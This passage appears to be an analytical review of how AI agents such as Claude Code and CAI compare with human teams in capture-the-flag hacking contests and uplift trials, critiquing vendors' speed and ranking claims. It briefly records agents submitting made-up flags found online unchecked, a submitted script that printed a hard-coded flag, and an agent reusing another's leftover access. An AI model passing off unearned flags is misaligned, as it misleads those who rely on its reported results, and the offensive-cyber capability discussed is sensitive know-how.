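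An AI agent's ranking could also depend on how long the contest lasted. In June, Airbnb ran an invitation-only contest for about 180 teams of up to five people from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, ahead of 97% of the field. Over the next two days it solved two more and dropped to 39th.

Anthropic's entries also varied in how much people did. For part of picoCTF, a researcher typed the challenges into Claude's ordinary chat window and discussed them with the model. Claude made its slowest progress this way and did much better when it could use Kali Linux, an operating system with security tools already installed. The 297th place therefore combines the work of an AI-assisted team with that of an agent. At AI vs. Humans, the researcher in charge was moving apartments, started Claude 32 minutes late and then left it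 to work. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed first among the AI teams if it had started on time.

Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once in that contest, but Hack The Box discusses the AI teams as though each had been limited to one agent. Anthropic defends parallel agents on the grounds that adding more of them is arguably easier than finding more human experts. That argument is good for estimating what somebody with a budget could do to a poorly protected system, but weaker for judging whether Claude is as good as a skilled person, who can't be copied 20 times when the contest begins. At a college defence contest in April 2026, described in The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), Anthropic ran up to 32 agents against teams of eight students.

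Live contests have the advantage of new challenges, which a model can't have seen in training. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, built a system for testing agents in live contests and ran three models with two agents in five of them. All the agents play under one team account, but the system keeps a separate record for each. When several agents solve the same challenge, it passes only the first correct flag to the contest. Under dynamic scoring, separate accounts would have lowered the human players' scores further.

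*From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), an overview by a contest player who works in mobile security, reports that the agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an older public test suite and 6.3% in the live contests. Part of the drop may be because the models had already seen some of the older challenges or their published solutions. When the researchers gave one agent web search on the old challenges, its score nearly doubled, and they found 63 cases in which it had copied a flag. But the live challenges may also have been harder, and it isn't possible to separate these effects using the two percentages.

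### Early leads and final places

Alias Robotics had its best result against human teams when its agent, CAI, entered an industrial contest in October 2025. Dragos, which protects factories and power plants from hackers, runs the contest every year, with challenges built around the equipment and network traffic of industrial sites. Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year* reports that more than 1,200 teams took part. CAI took the lead after seven hours, lost it by the tenth and finished sixth with 32 challenges solved. Three human teams solved 33.

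*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) explains that people at Alias Robotics fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and occasionally gave CAI hints. CAI was therefore an automated entrant, meaning one whose agents do most of the solving with or without supervision, and not a fully autonomous agent.

One 400-point challenge shows how much the human part could affect the timing. Players received a program called `danger.exe`, with instructions not to run it and a hint that the solution was "way simpler than string theory". CAI used a standard tool to list the file's readable text, searched it for the word "flag", and had the answer within about ninety seconds of receiving the file. It then kept checking for other hidden text, and the contest server recorded the flag more than six minutes after CAI had started.

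Alias Robotics' main claim about the contest is that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the top five human teams. That figure is based on the five teams' average time, which includes hxteam's 20 hours, although hxteam still finished second. CAI was 18% faster than the average of the other four teams and 3% faster than the fastest human team, which reached 10,000 points about ten minutes after CAI.

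The company also says its research design lowered CAI's final score, because the operators took every hint available and switched CAI off after 24 of the 48 hours. Neither choice can have lowered the score much. Dragos deducts one point per hint, and only on the two hardest of its five levels. Before deductions CAI had 18,900 points, the same as the teams in fourth and fifth place, so the hints probably explain why it finished behind them. They don't explain why it missed the top three, since each of those teams had solved Moot Force, a 1,000-point challenge that CAI had attempted and failed, even with human help. CAI solved its last challenge after about 20 hours, and its operators stopped it partly because they thought the remaining challenges were beyond it.

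*Cybersecurity AI*, the company's overview of its year, reports both CAI's highest rank during each contest and its final rank.

| Contest (2025) | Teams | Best place | Final place | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 | 6 | 21 | 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22 | 859 | 3 hours |
| Dragos | over 1,200 | 1 | 6 | 24 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 21 | 24 hours |
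| NeuroGrid | 155, all AI | 1 | 1 | 48 hours |

Palisade lists CAI 20th of 403 teams at AI vs. Humans. The overview says that CAI reached "Rank #1 at multiple events" in 2025 and concludes that Jeopardy contests are obsolete. CAI finished first in one of the five contests, where all its rivals were AI teams. Alias Robotics sells subscriptions to the model behind CAI.

The weakest claim concerns Pointer Overflow, a university contest that ran for 64 days. CAI entered on day 51, solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours and finished with 58. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues project that it would have reached the maximum score after about 80 hours of elapsed time, against the 31 to 54 days that the top human teams took. But CAI had already slowed sharply, solving only 14 challenges in its remaining 51 hours or so. The human times also count days in the contest rather than hours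 spent working on it.

### NeuroGrid

The closest thing to a direct comparison is NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Human-only teams and automated entrants competed in separate events, with the same 36 challenges and 72 hours to solve them. Nobody assigned teams to the events, although Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison. The people who built agents to compete for a prize were probably more motivated than the human field, where more than a quarter of registered teams never attempted a challenge.

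Humans supervised the AI teams, but Hack The Box doesn't describe the supervision in detail. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), a write-up by the entrant who came fifth, gives one example. 0ca solved no challenges by hand, but launched the agents on six machines, watched them and encouraged them to try something else when they gave up. For five challenges, 0ca worked with a model interactively in a code editor.

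0ca's fifth place was also partly a result of how much one person was willing to spend. 0ca began with a free model, which solved eight challenges, and moved cautiously to better ones to protect the budget. On the last day 0ca tried OpenAI's coding agent for the first time, and it solved four more, two of them rated hard. With another attempt, 0ca would run as many agents in parallel as there were challenges.

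Hack The Box's main finding is that, across all teams that attempted a challenge, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 for the top quarter of each field, 2.3 for the top tenth and 1.69 for the top 5%. The top 5% comparison includes only six of the 120 AI teams, against about 48 human teams.

The ratios are hard to interpret because of how Hack The Box calculated them. It worked out a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so that popular challenges wouldn't dominate. As a result, a few hard challenges that almost no human teams solved could raise the average a great deal. Suppose 50% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve an easy challenge, a ratio of 1.25, while 5% and 1% solve a hard one, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is about 3.1, although an AI team solves on average only 1.34 times as many challenges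 as a human team.

In the same report, among teams that had solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. The advantage of AI across the field was therefore 3.2 or 1.7, depending on whether one counts teams with no solves and how one averages. Either way, AI teams did better than human-only teams except at the very top.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges, two in binary exploitation and one involving blockchain code. 0ca suspects that the agents' tools were partly to blame in binary exploitation, because the debugger printed so much text that it filled the model's context window. If so, some of the gap between the human and AI teams came from the tools rather than the models.

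Reports differ on whether the AI teams were faster. Hack The Box reports that AI teams in the top 5% solved challenges about four times faster than human teams in the top 5%, and that AI teams as a whole were 43% faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, a summary of the same contest, reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average across all teams that solved at least one challenge. Both measures exclude time spent on challenges that a team failed to solve.

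The report also advises companies on staffing. It treats the whole field as "early career" workers, the top quarter as "mid career" and the top 5% as "elite", and recommends a different plan for each. But Hack The Box measured contest placement and didn't ask participants about their jobs. It addresses the advice to security executives, who also buy its training.

CAI won the AI event with 41 of the 45 flags (some challenges had more than one). Alias Robotics says that human teams needed more than a day to match the 10,517 points CAI scored in its first 64 minutes, and on that basis claims that CAI was twenty times as fast. But according to its own results section, the competitor that took over 24 hours was 0ca, whose agents had started out on a free model. The claim therefore compares two automated entrants with different budgets and doesn't measure human speed.

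### Contests in 2026

By early 2026 agents were winning some of the easier contests. At BSidesSF, sixteen teams tied on the maximum score, and Veria Labs took first place with an agent that solved all 52 challenges. The agent ran several models on each challenge at once, and a coordinating model passed useful findings between them. Include Security reports that the top ten teams had all automated the whole process. Their software checked for new challenges, started several agents on each one at release, and submitted a flag as soon as an agent found one.

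Include Security's own player ran Claude Code on a $100-a-month plan, steering it occasionally, and it solved almost every challenge. That was far from enough to reach the top ten, because speed broke ties and a team's speed depended on how many agents it could afford to run. The player had come fifth the year before and estimates a finish of about 75th in 2026 without AI, though their skill had presumably not declined. Harder contests still separated teams in April 2026, when Include Security wrote that AI on its own could not solve most of the challenges at contests such as hxp and DEF CON.

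Hack The Box counted agents on an ordinary scoreboard in its 2026 contest for company teams. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 93 accounts that teams had marked as agents, across 54 teams. These accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags, so an agent account submitted roughly one and a half times as many flags as the average account. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account. Hack The Box doesn't claim that agents caused those rankings, and strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents. The count also leaves out players who ask a chatbot for help and submit the flag from a personal account.

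An AI agent competed as a special guest in the July 2026 final of Codegate, a South Korean contest. KAIST, a Korean research university, developed it with the contest's organisers. According to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026), the agent searched for flaws and worked on patches at the same time as the human finalists, and the Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won the open division. The newspaper gives no score for the agent, so little can be concluded about how it compares with the finalists. Even with a score, the comparison would have needed some care, because the rules on CTFtime limited each human team to four people, all physically present, and that limit has no obvious equivalent for software.

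Most other claims from 2026 come from the entrants. claw-stack reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that its group of agents placed 20th of 362 teams at BearcatCTF after running unattended for 24 hours. AUTOCRYPT (2026), which sells vehicle security, announced that its team won the car-hacking contest at DEF CON in August against 83 teams, after finishing third in 2025. It said the team used AI analysis together with its own experts. Contest organisers can confirm the places, but it is harder to establish whether AI made the difference for AUTOCRYPT, since the challenges and rival teams may also have changed.

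In March 2026 Tenzai, a startup that sells automated penetration testing, announced that its agent ranked in the top 1% on six hacking platforms. Its chief executive said that this meant outperforming more than 125,000 "human experts", according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026). But the 125,000 are everyone ranked below the agent, whatever their expertise, and the platforms include pwnable.tw and websec.fr, practice sites open all year where anyone can register, solve one easy challenge and never return. Tenzai says that some of the challenges had restricted write-ups, to reduce the chance that its agent had learned the answers in training. On the other challenges, solutions seen in training could account for part of the agent's ranking.

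## Experiments that gave humans and agents the same new challenges

Researchers can't control who enters a live contest, what the entrants have seen before or how long they work, but in an experiment they can control some of this. Researchers at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, and IBM ran a campus contest with unpublished challenges, so no agent could have seen the solutions in training or on the web. They gave the same challenges to twelve agents, the best of which would have placed second. RAND, an American research institute, gave people up to eight hours on a set of challenges and later gave the same set to an agent, which solved each one in under an hour.

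Many of the people also used AI, and the agents had their own advantages and handicaps, so neither experiment simply compares people with machines.

### The campus contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a 24-hour Jeopardy contest with 17 challenges, which the organisers wrote with help from a security firm. Point values were fixed at 300 for each of the nine easy challenges, 500 for each of the six medium ones and 1,000 for each of the two hard ones, for a total of 7,700. The researchers judged most of the challenges slightly harder than CSAW's, with one or two at the level of picoCTF and two or three approaching DEF CON's.

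Of the 95 people who played, 41 joined the study. Thirty-four of them were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a contest, and only five had entered more than four. They filled in surveys and used CTFriend, a chatbot that recorded their conversations. It offered Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and the smaller Haiku 3.5. CTFriend could explain a challenge and write code, but the players ran the code and submitted the flags themselves.

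The agents used the same three models, each in four harnesses. One harness was Claude Code. Two came from research groups and were designed specifically for security challenges: the New York University (NYU) agent and the agent published with Cybench, a test suite. The fourth was a proprietary agent that had been among the best at NeuroGrid's AI event. Each agent received the description, category, points and files that the human players saw.

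An agent got up to three attempts at each challenge, with a bigger budget each time. The limits for Sonnet 4.5 were $3, $5 and $10, so it could spend up to $18 on one challenge. The limits were higher for Opus 4.1 ($10, $15 and $20), which costs more to run, and lower for Haiku 3.5 ($1, $3 and $5). An attempt ended when the agent found the flag or reached the spending limit.

### What the agents solved

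The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 did best. It solved 12 of 17 challenges (eight easy, three medium and one hard) and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second on the human scoreboard. The model cost $96.32 to use (the paper also gives $95.32), and more than half of that went on five miscellaneous challenges, of which the agent solved two. Claude Code with the same model solved one fewer easy challenge, for a total of 11, and scored 4,600 points, level with the human team in third place.

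The researchers write that the best agent ran for roughly four hours, about a fifth of the time the human teams had. But the average times in their results add up to about 14.7 hours for that agent and 3.9 hours for Claude Code, so the four-hour figure may be for Claude Code.

The table gives the number of challenges that each combination solved.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
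| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved from 3 to 12 challenges, depending on the harness. The proprietary agent and Claude Code let the model run any terminal command and install any tools it wanted. The other two harnesses gave it a fixed set of tools or special commands that it probably knew less well from training. For example, the NYU agent's network tool couldn't maintain a back-and-forth session with a website, and the agent solved neither web challenge with any model. With the weaker Haiku 3.5, however, the proprietary agent did no better than the NYU agent.

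The solve rates for individual challenges imply that 43 human teams took part and solved an average of 4.3 challenges each. Five of the twelve agents solved more than that, and the other seven solved fewer. Someone who had tested only the Cybench agent could have accurately reported that agents did worse than students.

### Results by category

The next table gives the average share of human teams, and of the twelve agents, that solved a challenge in each category.

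| Category | Challenges | Human teams | All twelve agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 3 | 47% | 50% | 3 of 3 |
| Forensics | 4 | 33% | 44% | 3 of 4 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20% | 17% | 2 of 3 |
| Web | 2 | 7% | 21% | 2 of 2 |
| Other | 5 | 17% | 28% | 2 of 5 |

The study itself reports much larger gaps for some categories, including 56 percentage points for "other", because it adds up the differences for individual challenges instead of averaging them.

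Agents did well on challenges they could solve by reading a file, writing a program and running it. Most cryptography challenges are like that, and four of the twelve agents solved all three cryptography challenges. The forensics challenges mostly called for a few simple steps to pull data out of a damaged file, and an agent can repeat such steps much faster than a person.

Reverse engineering, which needs more complicated tools and longer chains of reasoning, was the only category in which human teams did better, and the margin was small. NeuroGrid had a similar pattern. According to Help Net Security, reverse engineering had one of the smallest gaps between AI and human teams there, while secure coding and blockchain had the largest. But human teams led on campus only because the agents' average included the weaker agents. The best agent solved two of the three reverse-engineering challenges,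 while the average human team solved fewer than one.

The best agent solved 12 challenges, which included every challenge that any of the twelve agents solved. The human teams collectively solved the same 12 and two more, each of which only one team managed. Nobody solved the other three. The best agent's advantage was that it alone solved nearly everything the human teams solved collectively, while almost every human team missed some of those 12.

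One of the study's challenge authors read the logs of three challenges that the NYU agent, the Cybench agent and Claude Code had all failed. One was a programming puzzle told as a story. Claude Code misunderstood the story, wrote a solution that failed, and kept rewording it until time ran out. Another required players to recover data from the firmware of unfamiliar hardware, and the agents lacked both the background knowledge and a suitable environment. A human team using CTFriend completed the first part of that challenge, which was further than any of the three agents got.

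### How much second place means

The human players had AI help, so the contest didn't measure students on their own. It was closer to a comparison between Claude using a terminal directly and Claude working through a student. Before the event, 80% of the players in the study expected to work with the chatbot, CTFriend, by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When CTFriend suggested a command, players typically sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions without running them.

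The researchers conclude that the human players were often the bottleneck. Players with a lot of experience using AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the chatbot, compared with 27% for those with little. Some novices, including one who asked for a target's social security number, also ran into refusals that better prompts would have avoided.

The chat window may also have limited the students. A student who doesn't know where a browser keeps its cookies can't paste the sticker shop's cookie into a chatbot, while an agent with a terminal can fetch it directly. Claude's slow progress at picoCTF also suggests this, since a researcher was typing for it in a chat window. The campus study can't separate the effect of the students from the effect of the chat window, because no agent worked through one and no student team had a documented agent of its own.

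It is unclear which way the chatbot biased the comparison. If it helped the students, the agent beat stronger competition than unaided students would have provided. But players also complained that its faulty reasoning and broken code wasted their time. Although one of the models they had been using would have come second in the contest, after the event players expected AI to solve fewer challenges than they had before it, and only 44% still planned to use it for security work.

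The campus contest's challenges were also difficult, and few of the human competitors had practised on similar ones, so "ahead of most human teams" mostly means ahead of undergraduates. Beating them is weak evidence of how agents would do against stronger players, such as the human team that solved more challenges than any AI team at NeuroGrid.

Picking the best of 12 agents after the fact usually exaggerates how good agents are, because some of the winner's margin is luck. Luck probably explains little of it here, because every harness did better with Sonnet 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, and the proprietary agent and Claude Code led with both models. The selection matters more for estimating how someone would have done by entering a single agent. A person choosing in advance might have picked the NYU agent, which was built for capture-the-flag challenges, and solved seven challenges instead of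 12. Claude Code's score was also the best of several, because the researchers tried six prompts and reported the one that did best. The prompts differed in details such as a warning about pitfalls or a plea not to give up early.

The three attempts are easier to defend, because human players could also return to a challenge as often as they liked in 24 hours. The weaker teams did so a lot. In 23% of cases, they followed one request to solve a whole challenge with another for the same challenge, usually in the same conversation, where the model's input still included the earlier mistakes. Still, the agent achieved its 12 solves with up to three attempts and a rising budget, so they shouldn't be taken as the result of a single run.

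The proprietary agent's developers also ran it themselves, at the researchers' request, on a server with 64 processor cores and 756 gigabytes of memory, while Claude Code ran on a virtual machine with eight cores and 7.4 gigabytes. Developers have a strong incentive to get the best performance from their own product, which helps show what the agent can do but makes the comparison between harnesses less even.

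### The developers step in

The proprietary agent also has a mode in which a person can watch it work and intervene. After the main runs, the researchers asked its developers to use this mode to retry the five challenges it had failed. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 points and would have put the agent first. The best human team must therefore have scored between 4,900 and 5,700.

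One of the two was a reverse-engineering challenge, a Linux program with a window that asked for a password and revealed the flag if the password was right. The agent had tried to run the program to see what it did. Its environment had no display, so the program crashed, and the agent spent the rest of its budget trying to make it start. In the second run, a person with reverse-engineering experience stepped in three times:

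1. The person told the agent to stop trying to run the program and read its code instead.
2. The agent needed a well-known list of leaked passwords, but a firewall had blocked the download. The person supplied the file.
3. After the agent had worked out how the program decrypted the flag, the person suggested looking more widely through the code. The agent then discovered that it had to reproduce thousands of calls to a random-number function, and did so.

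Only one human team had solved this challenge during the contest. Claude Code and the NYU agent appear to have failed it after getting most of the way. They found the scrambled form of the password but couldn't crack it.

The 5,700 points are not a contest result, because the developers worked after the event on the five challenges they knew had failed, while no human team got a second try at the ones it had missed. Supplying the password list only repaired a fault in the test, since any student could have downloaded it, and the autonomous score might have been higher without that fault. Telling the agent to read the code instead of running it, however, was expert help, and an agent that needs that advice has not solved the challenge alone.

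### Contests in which every team used AI

The developers' result suggests that a person and an agent together do better than either alone. A competition run alongside CSAW, in which teams solve challenges with language models, provides more evidence on this. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the main 2025 event, which gave teams of up to three people ten days for 16 challenges. For each challenge, teams could talk to a chatbot, build an autonomous agent, or combine the two.

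Seventeen teams that used a chatbot solved 2.7 challenges on average. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three teams that combined the two approaches averaged 7.7. The combined teams did especially well in reverse engineering, where they solved 44% of the challenges, compared with 12% for the chatbot teams and none for the agent teams. That fits the campus result, in which a few words from a person enabled an agent to solve a reverse-engineering challenge.

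The numbers are too small to support many conclusions, and Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to autonomy. Teams chose how to work, and those that could build an agent probably already knew more about security and programming. Teams also used different models. The rubric gave only 30% of the marks for solving challenges and 50% for creativity, with a bonus for autonomous approaches, so teams weren't necessarily trying to solve as many challenges as possible.

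The averages also include only the 22 of 38 teams that had at least one valid solve. If three of the 16 excluded teams had built agents, counting them would lower the average for agents from 5.5 to 2.2, below the average for chatbot teams.

The study's most useful part may be its checks on how teams got their flags. The challenges came from earlier CSAW contests, and the organisers distributed them with the correct flags included for verification, so a team or its agent could have found an answer without solving the challenge. The organisers therefore required complete chat logs or agent records and gave no credit for a flag that appeared without the steps leading to it.

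Eight submissions were rejected over 2024 and 2025. In one, for a cryptography challenge, a script correctly found that two encryption keys shared a factor and used it to break both keys, but instead of decrypting the flag, it printed one that somebody had typed into the script. In another, for a challenge called "lost pyramid", a team had entered an autonomous agent but given it a prompt that named the flaws and explained how to exploit them. An ordinary scoreboard would have counted both as solves.

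The chat logs also resemble those from the campus contest. Xi and colleagues had a language model classify 48 conversations, and people who checked 15 of them agreed with 12 of its labels. In 29 of the 48, the AI did essentially all the problem-solving, and these exchanges averaged fewer than two rounds. In seven, the person and the AI reasoned together, typically over about ten rounds. So a "humans with AI" team is often a person passing a question to a model.

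### RAND's people and RAND's agent

RAND's trial, unlike the campus contest and the CSAW competition, included a group of people working without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on the trial's 157 participants, who attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the work to find out how much access to AI adds to what less skilled attackers can do, an effect researchers call "uplift". Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half could not.

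The participants attempted three attack chains, in which each step depends on the one before, as in a real break-in. Nearly all failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with a technical background, but the differences were generally too small to rule out chance. The 157 participants were split by both skill and access to AI, so the groups averaged about 40 people.

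AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding". It may have taught novices the basics or simply motivated them to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences could also be due to chance. The speeds are hard to interpret because AI may have enabled some slower novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, which would lower the AI group's average speed. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

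A few months later, RAND tried the same challenges with Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with hung processes.

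| | People without AI | People with chatbots | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Sept 2025 to Jan 2026 | Sept 2025 to Jan 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Models | None | 2025 models | Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Who runs the commands | The participant | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Up to 8 hours | Up to 8 hours | Under 1 hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Nearly all failed | Nearly all failed | All solved |

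The first two columns differ only in access to AI, so comparing them is a fair test of what chatbots added. The last two differ in several ways. The models are newer, the agent runs its own commands, and no participant has to understand the output or stay motivated for eight hours. To measure how much each change contributed to the improvement, RAND would have needed at least two more groups: people using the 2026 models as chatbots, and Claude Code running the 2025 models.

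In the campus contest, Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that RAND's participants also used, solved 10 of the 17 challenges inside the proprietary agent. Most human teams that could consult the same model through CTFriend solved far fewer. This suggests that a good part of RAND's improvement came from switching from a chatbot to an agent, not just from newer models. The comparison is rough, because the challenges and the people were different.

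For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift trials. The emerging solutions they describe include standard task libraries and test infrastructure with recorded versions. With both, another team could run the combinations that RAND lacked, if the companies still offered the older models.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. Their test supports this as far as the challenges go, but the agent was run by researchers imitating a novice. They knew that the challenges could be solved and could recognise a hung process. Actual novices would probably succeed less often, though perhaps only slightly less if the agent needs as little help as the researchers report.

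### An agent that continued another's work

In RAND's retest, one AI model used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this mainly as a security finding. If a company cleans up only partly after a break-in, the next attacker's agent may find what is left and get in faster and more cheaply. It would also be harder to work out who did what.

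Reusing a target machine can also distort measurements, because solving a step in an attack chain often changes the machine, for instance by creating an account or leaving a program behind. Suppose a chain has five steps that take ten minutes each, and the first agent completes it in 50 minutes but leaves an administrator account on the machine. If a second agent finds the account and can skip the first three steps, it finishes in 20 minutes. The second agent would appear two and a half times as fast, although the two might be equally good. When both agents solve everything, they can be compared only on time and cost, and leftover changes distort both.

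Researchers can avoid this by restoring the target from a clean copy before each run. Restoring it also matters when one agent gets several attempts, as on campus, because a second attempt could benefit from changes the first left on the server. It matters less for challenges like the sticker shop, where solving the challenge doesn't change the server.

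## What years of contest records show about open scoreboards

In both experiments, the researchers controlled who had access to AI. Organisers of an open contest usually don't know who is using it. But many contests run every year in a similar form, and their records show how results across the whole field changed as AI models improved.

### Six years of picoCTF

picoCTF has the longest of these records. Kearns and colleagues compare its contests from 2021 to 2026, paying most attention to the teams ranked 6th to 50th, which are strong without being the very best.

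| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams that solved everything within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top fifty teams all solved every challenge and tied on score, so finishing time decided their ranking. One team finished in less than eight hours. The contest had reached saturation, the point at which so many entrants solve everything that scores no longer separate them.

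Kearns and colleagues date the start of the change to 2023, but the table doesn't really support that. From 2022 to 2025 the share of hard challenges solved fluctuated without a trend, and in 2025 none of these teams finished within a day. The score gap had already fallen to 1,800 points by 2023 and then barely moved for two years. The 2022 gap isn't comparable because the organisers had expanded the challenge set. The drop that most needs explaining is from 1,500 points to zero in a single year. Players had chatbots for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 contests, yet scores at the top stayed spread out. The timing fits coding agents better than chatbots, and Include Security also dates the change it saw at BSidesSF to late 2025 and early 2026.

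The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge also fell, from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The mean in 2026 was 29 minutes, so a few hard challenges must have taken much longer than the rest.

These times describe only the fastest team on each challenge, and one good group of agents could account for most of them. They also count from the start of the contest, so they include any time before somebody starts on a challenge. If a team solves ten hard challenges one after another, taking 30 minutes on each, its solves come an average of 165 minutes into the contest. A team with an agent on each challenge, working no faster, would average 30. The effect is smaller across all the teams in a contest, because different teams start on different challenges, but part of the drop to 5 minutes could come from working in parallel.

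The solve rate across the whole field is better evidence about ordinary teams. For hard challenges, it was 5% to 7% in earlier years and more than 18% in 2026.

### Newcomers and returning players

Most picoCTF participants each year are competing for the first time. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20% and 26% of the active newcomers solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026 nearly half did, and nearly a quarter solved three or more, compared with 6% in 2021. Among American middle and high school teams, the share that solved at least one hard challenge rose from about one in five to one in two in a year. Some apparent newcomers may be experienced players with new accounts, but that was also possible in earlier years.

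Returning players, by contrast, seem to have become less likely to improve. Of those whose second contest came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, the share of the field they beat. Of those whose second contest came after 2023, only 41% did.

Kearns and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the field improved, so a player had to improve a lot just to keep the same percentile. The other is that players who leaned on AI didn't develop their own skill. The second doesn't fit the measurement very well, because the percentile is based on the score, and leaning on AI should raise a player's score whatever happens to their skill.

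The 84% is also an unreliable baseline. It comes from 800 players who competed in both 2021 and 2022, and the 2022 contest had an expanded beginner track. If the track attracted many beginners, returning players would have risen in the rankings without improving. The gap between 84% and 41% is therefore weak evidence that AI has harmed anyone's learning.

### Whether AI was the cause

CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs picoCTF, can't see what software its players use on their own computers. Kearns and colleagues therefore argue that AI is the explanation by ruling out three others: easier challenges, leaked flags and stronger players.

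Easier challenges would have produced most of the pattern in the record, including faster solves, better newcomers and ties at the top. The picoCTF organisers write that the complexity of the 2026 set was stable and that similar problems used to go unsolved for days. The first claim is their judgement of their own work, and organisers are poor judges of difficulty. The second is hard to square with their own data, in which the median first-solve time for a year never exceeded 340 minutes. The best reason to doubt that easier challenges explain the pattern is that BSidesSF, which has different authors, saturated in the same spring. It would be quite a coincidence if both sets of authors had suddenly started writing easier challenges.

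Leaked flags are a less likely explanation for the fast solves of 2026. In earlier years, leaks led to late clusters of solves among weaker teams, but the 2026 solves came as soon as the contest opened, from teams at the top of the scoreboard. A leak before the opening could have had the same effect, but only if it covered every hard challenge and reached fifty teams. Leaks could still account for a little of the improvement among newcomers, since some websites claimed to have picoCTF flags.

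The argument against a stronger field is the weakest. Kearns and colleagues reason that a more talented intake would have raised results uniformly, whereas newcomers improved and returning players fell back. But better newcomers would push everyone else down the rankings. Better evidence against a stronger field is that newcomers' results were flat for years and then doubled in one, since students don't usually become twice as good in a year.

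The weakest teams may also have stopped entering. Anthropic counted 6,533 teams with a solve at picoCTF 2025, and CyLab counts 2,978 teams in 2026. The two counts probably don't cover the same thing, since CyLab's averages nearly five players per team and so seems to leave out people playing alone. If casual teams did leave, the solve rate across the field would have risen even if no one improved, but their leaving couldn't have caused the tie among the top fifty.

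Some evidence of AI use is more direct. The platform logged automated scans and wrong flags arriving faster than a person could submit them. Several players contacted CyLab to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found made-up flags on other websites and submitted them unchecked. *picoCTF 2026 Writeup* (2026) reports a 52nd-place finish by a solo player who used Claude and gave it all the blockchain challenges. Blockchain was a new subject at picoCTF that year, and its two hard challenges got about four-fifths as many solves as its two medium ones. CyLab describes the people who attempted the hard ones as a self-selected group with relevant knowledge, but agents that found both levels easy would produce the same numbers.

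AI is by far the most likely main cause of the 2026 break. Contest records can't show how many teams used it, or whether it explained the flaw to a typical newcomer or just gave them the flag.

### Hack The Box's three-year trend

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers three editions of the company's annual contest for corporate security teams.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
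| Median time of a solve, counted from the start | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Teams that solved everything | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Four-fifths of the fall in the median came between 2024 and 2025, while the jump in completed boards came a year later, as at picoCTF. If agents had caused both changes, they would likely have happened at the same time, so something else probably explains much of the earlier fall.

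The median is also easy to misread, because it gives the point in the contest by which half of all solves had arrived, not how long a solve takes. Suppose ten teams each solve ten challenges, spread evenly over 40 hours, so that the median solve arrives at hour 20. The next year the same teams do the same, but ten beginner teams join, each solving five easy challenges in the first ten hours before giving up. Now 75 of the 150 solves arrive in the first ten hours, so the median falls to hour 10 although no team has become faster.

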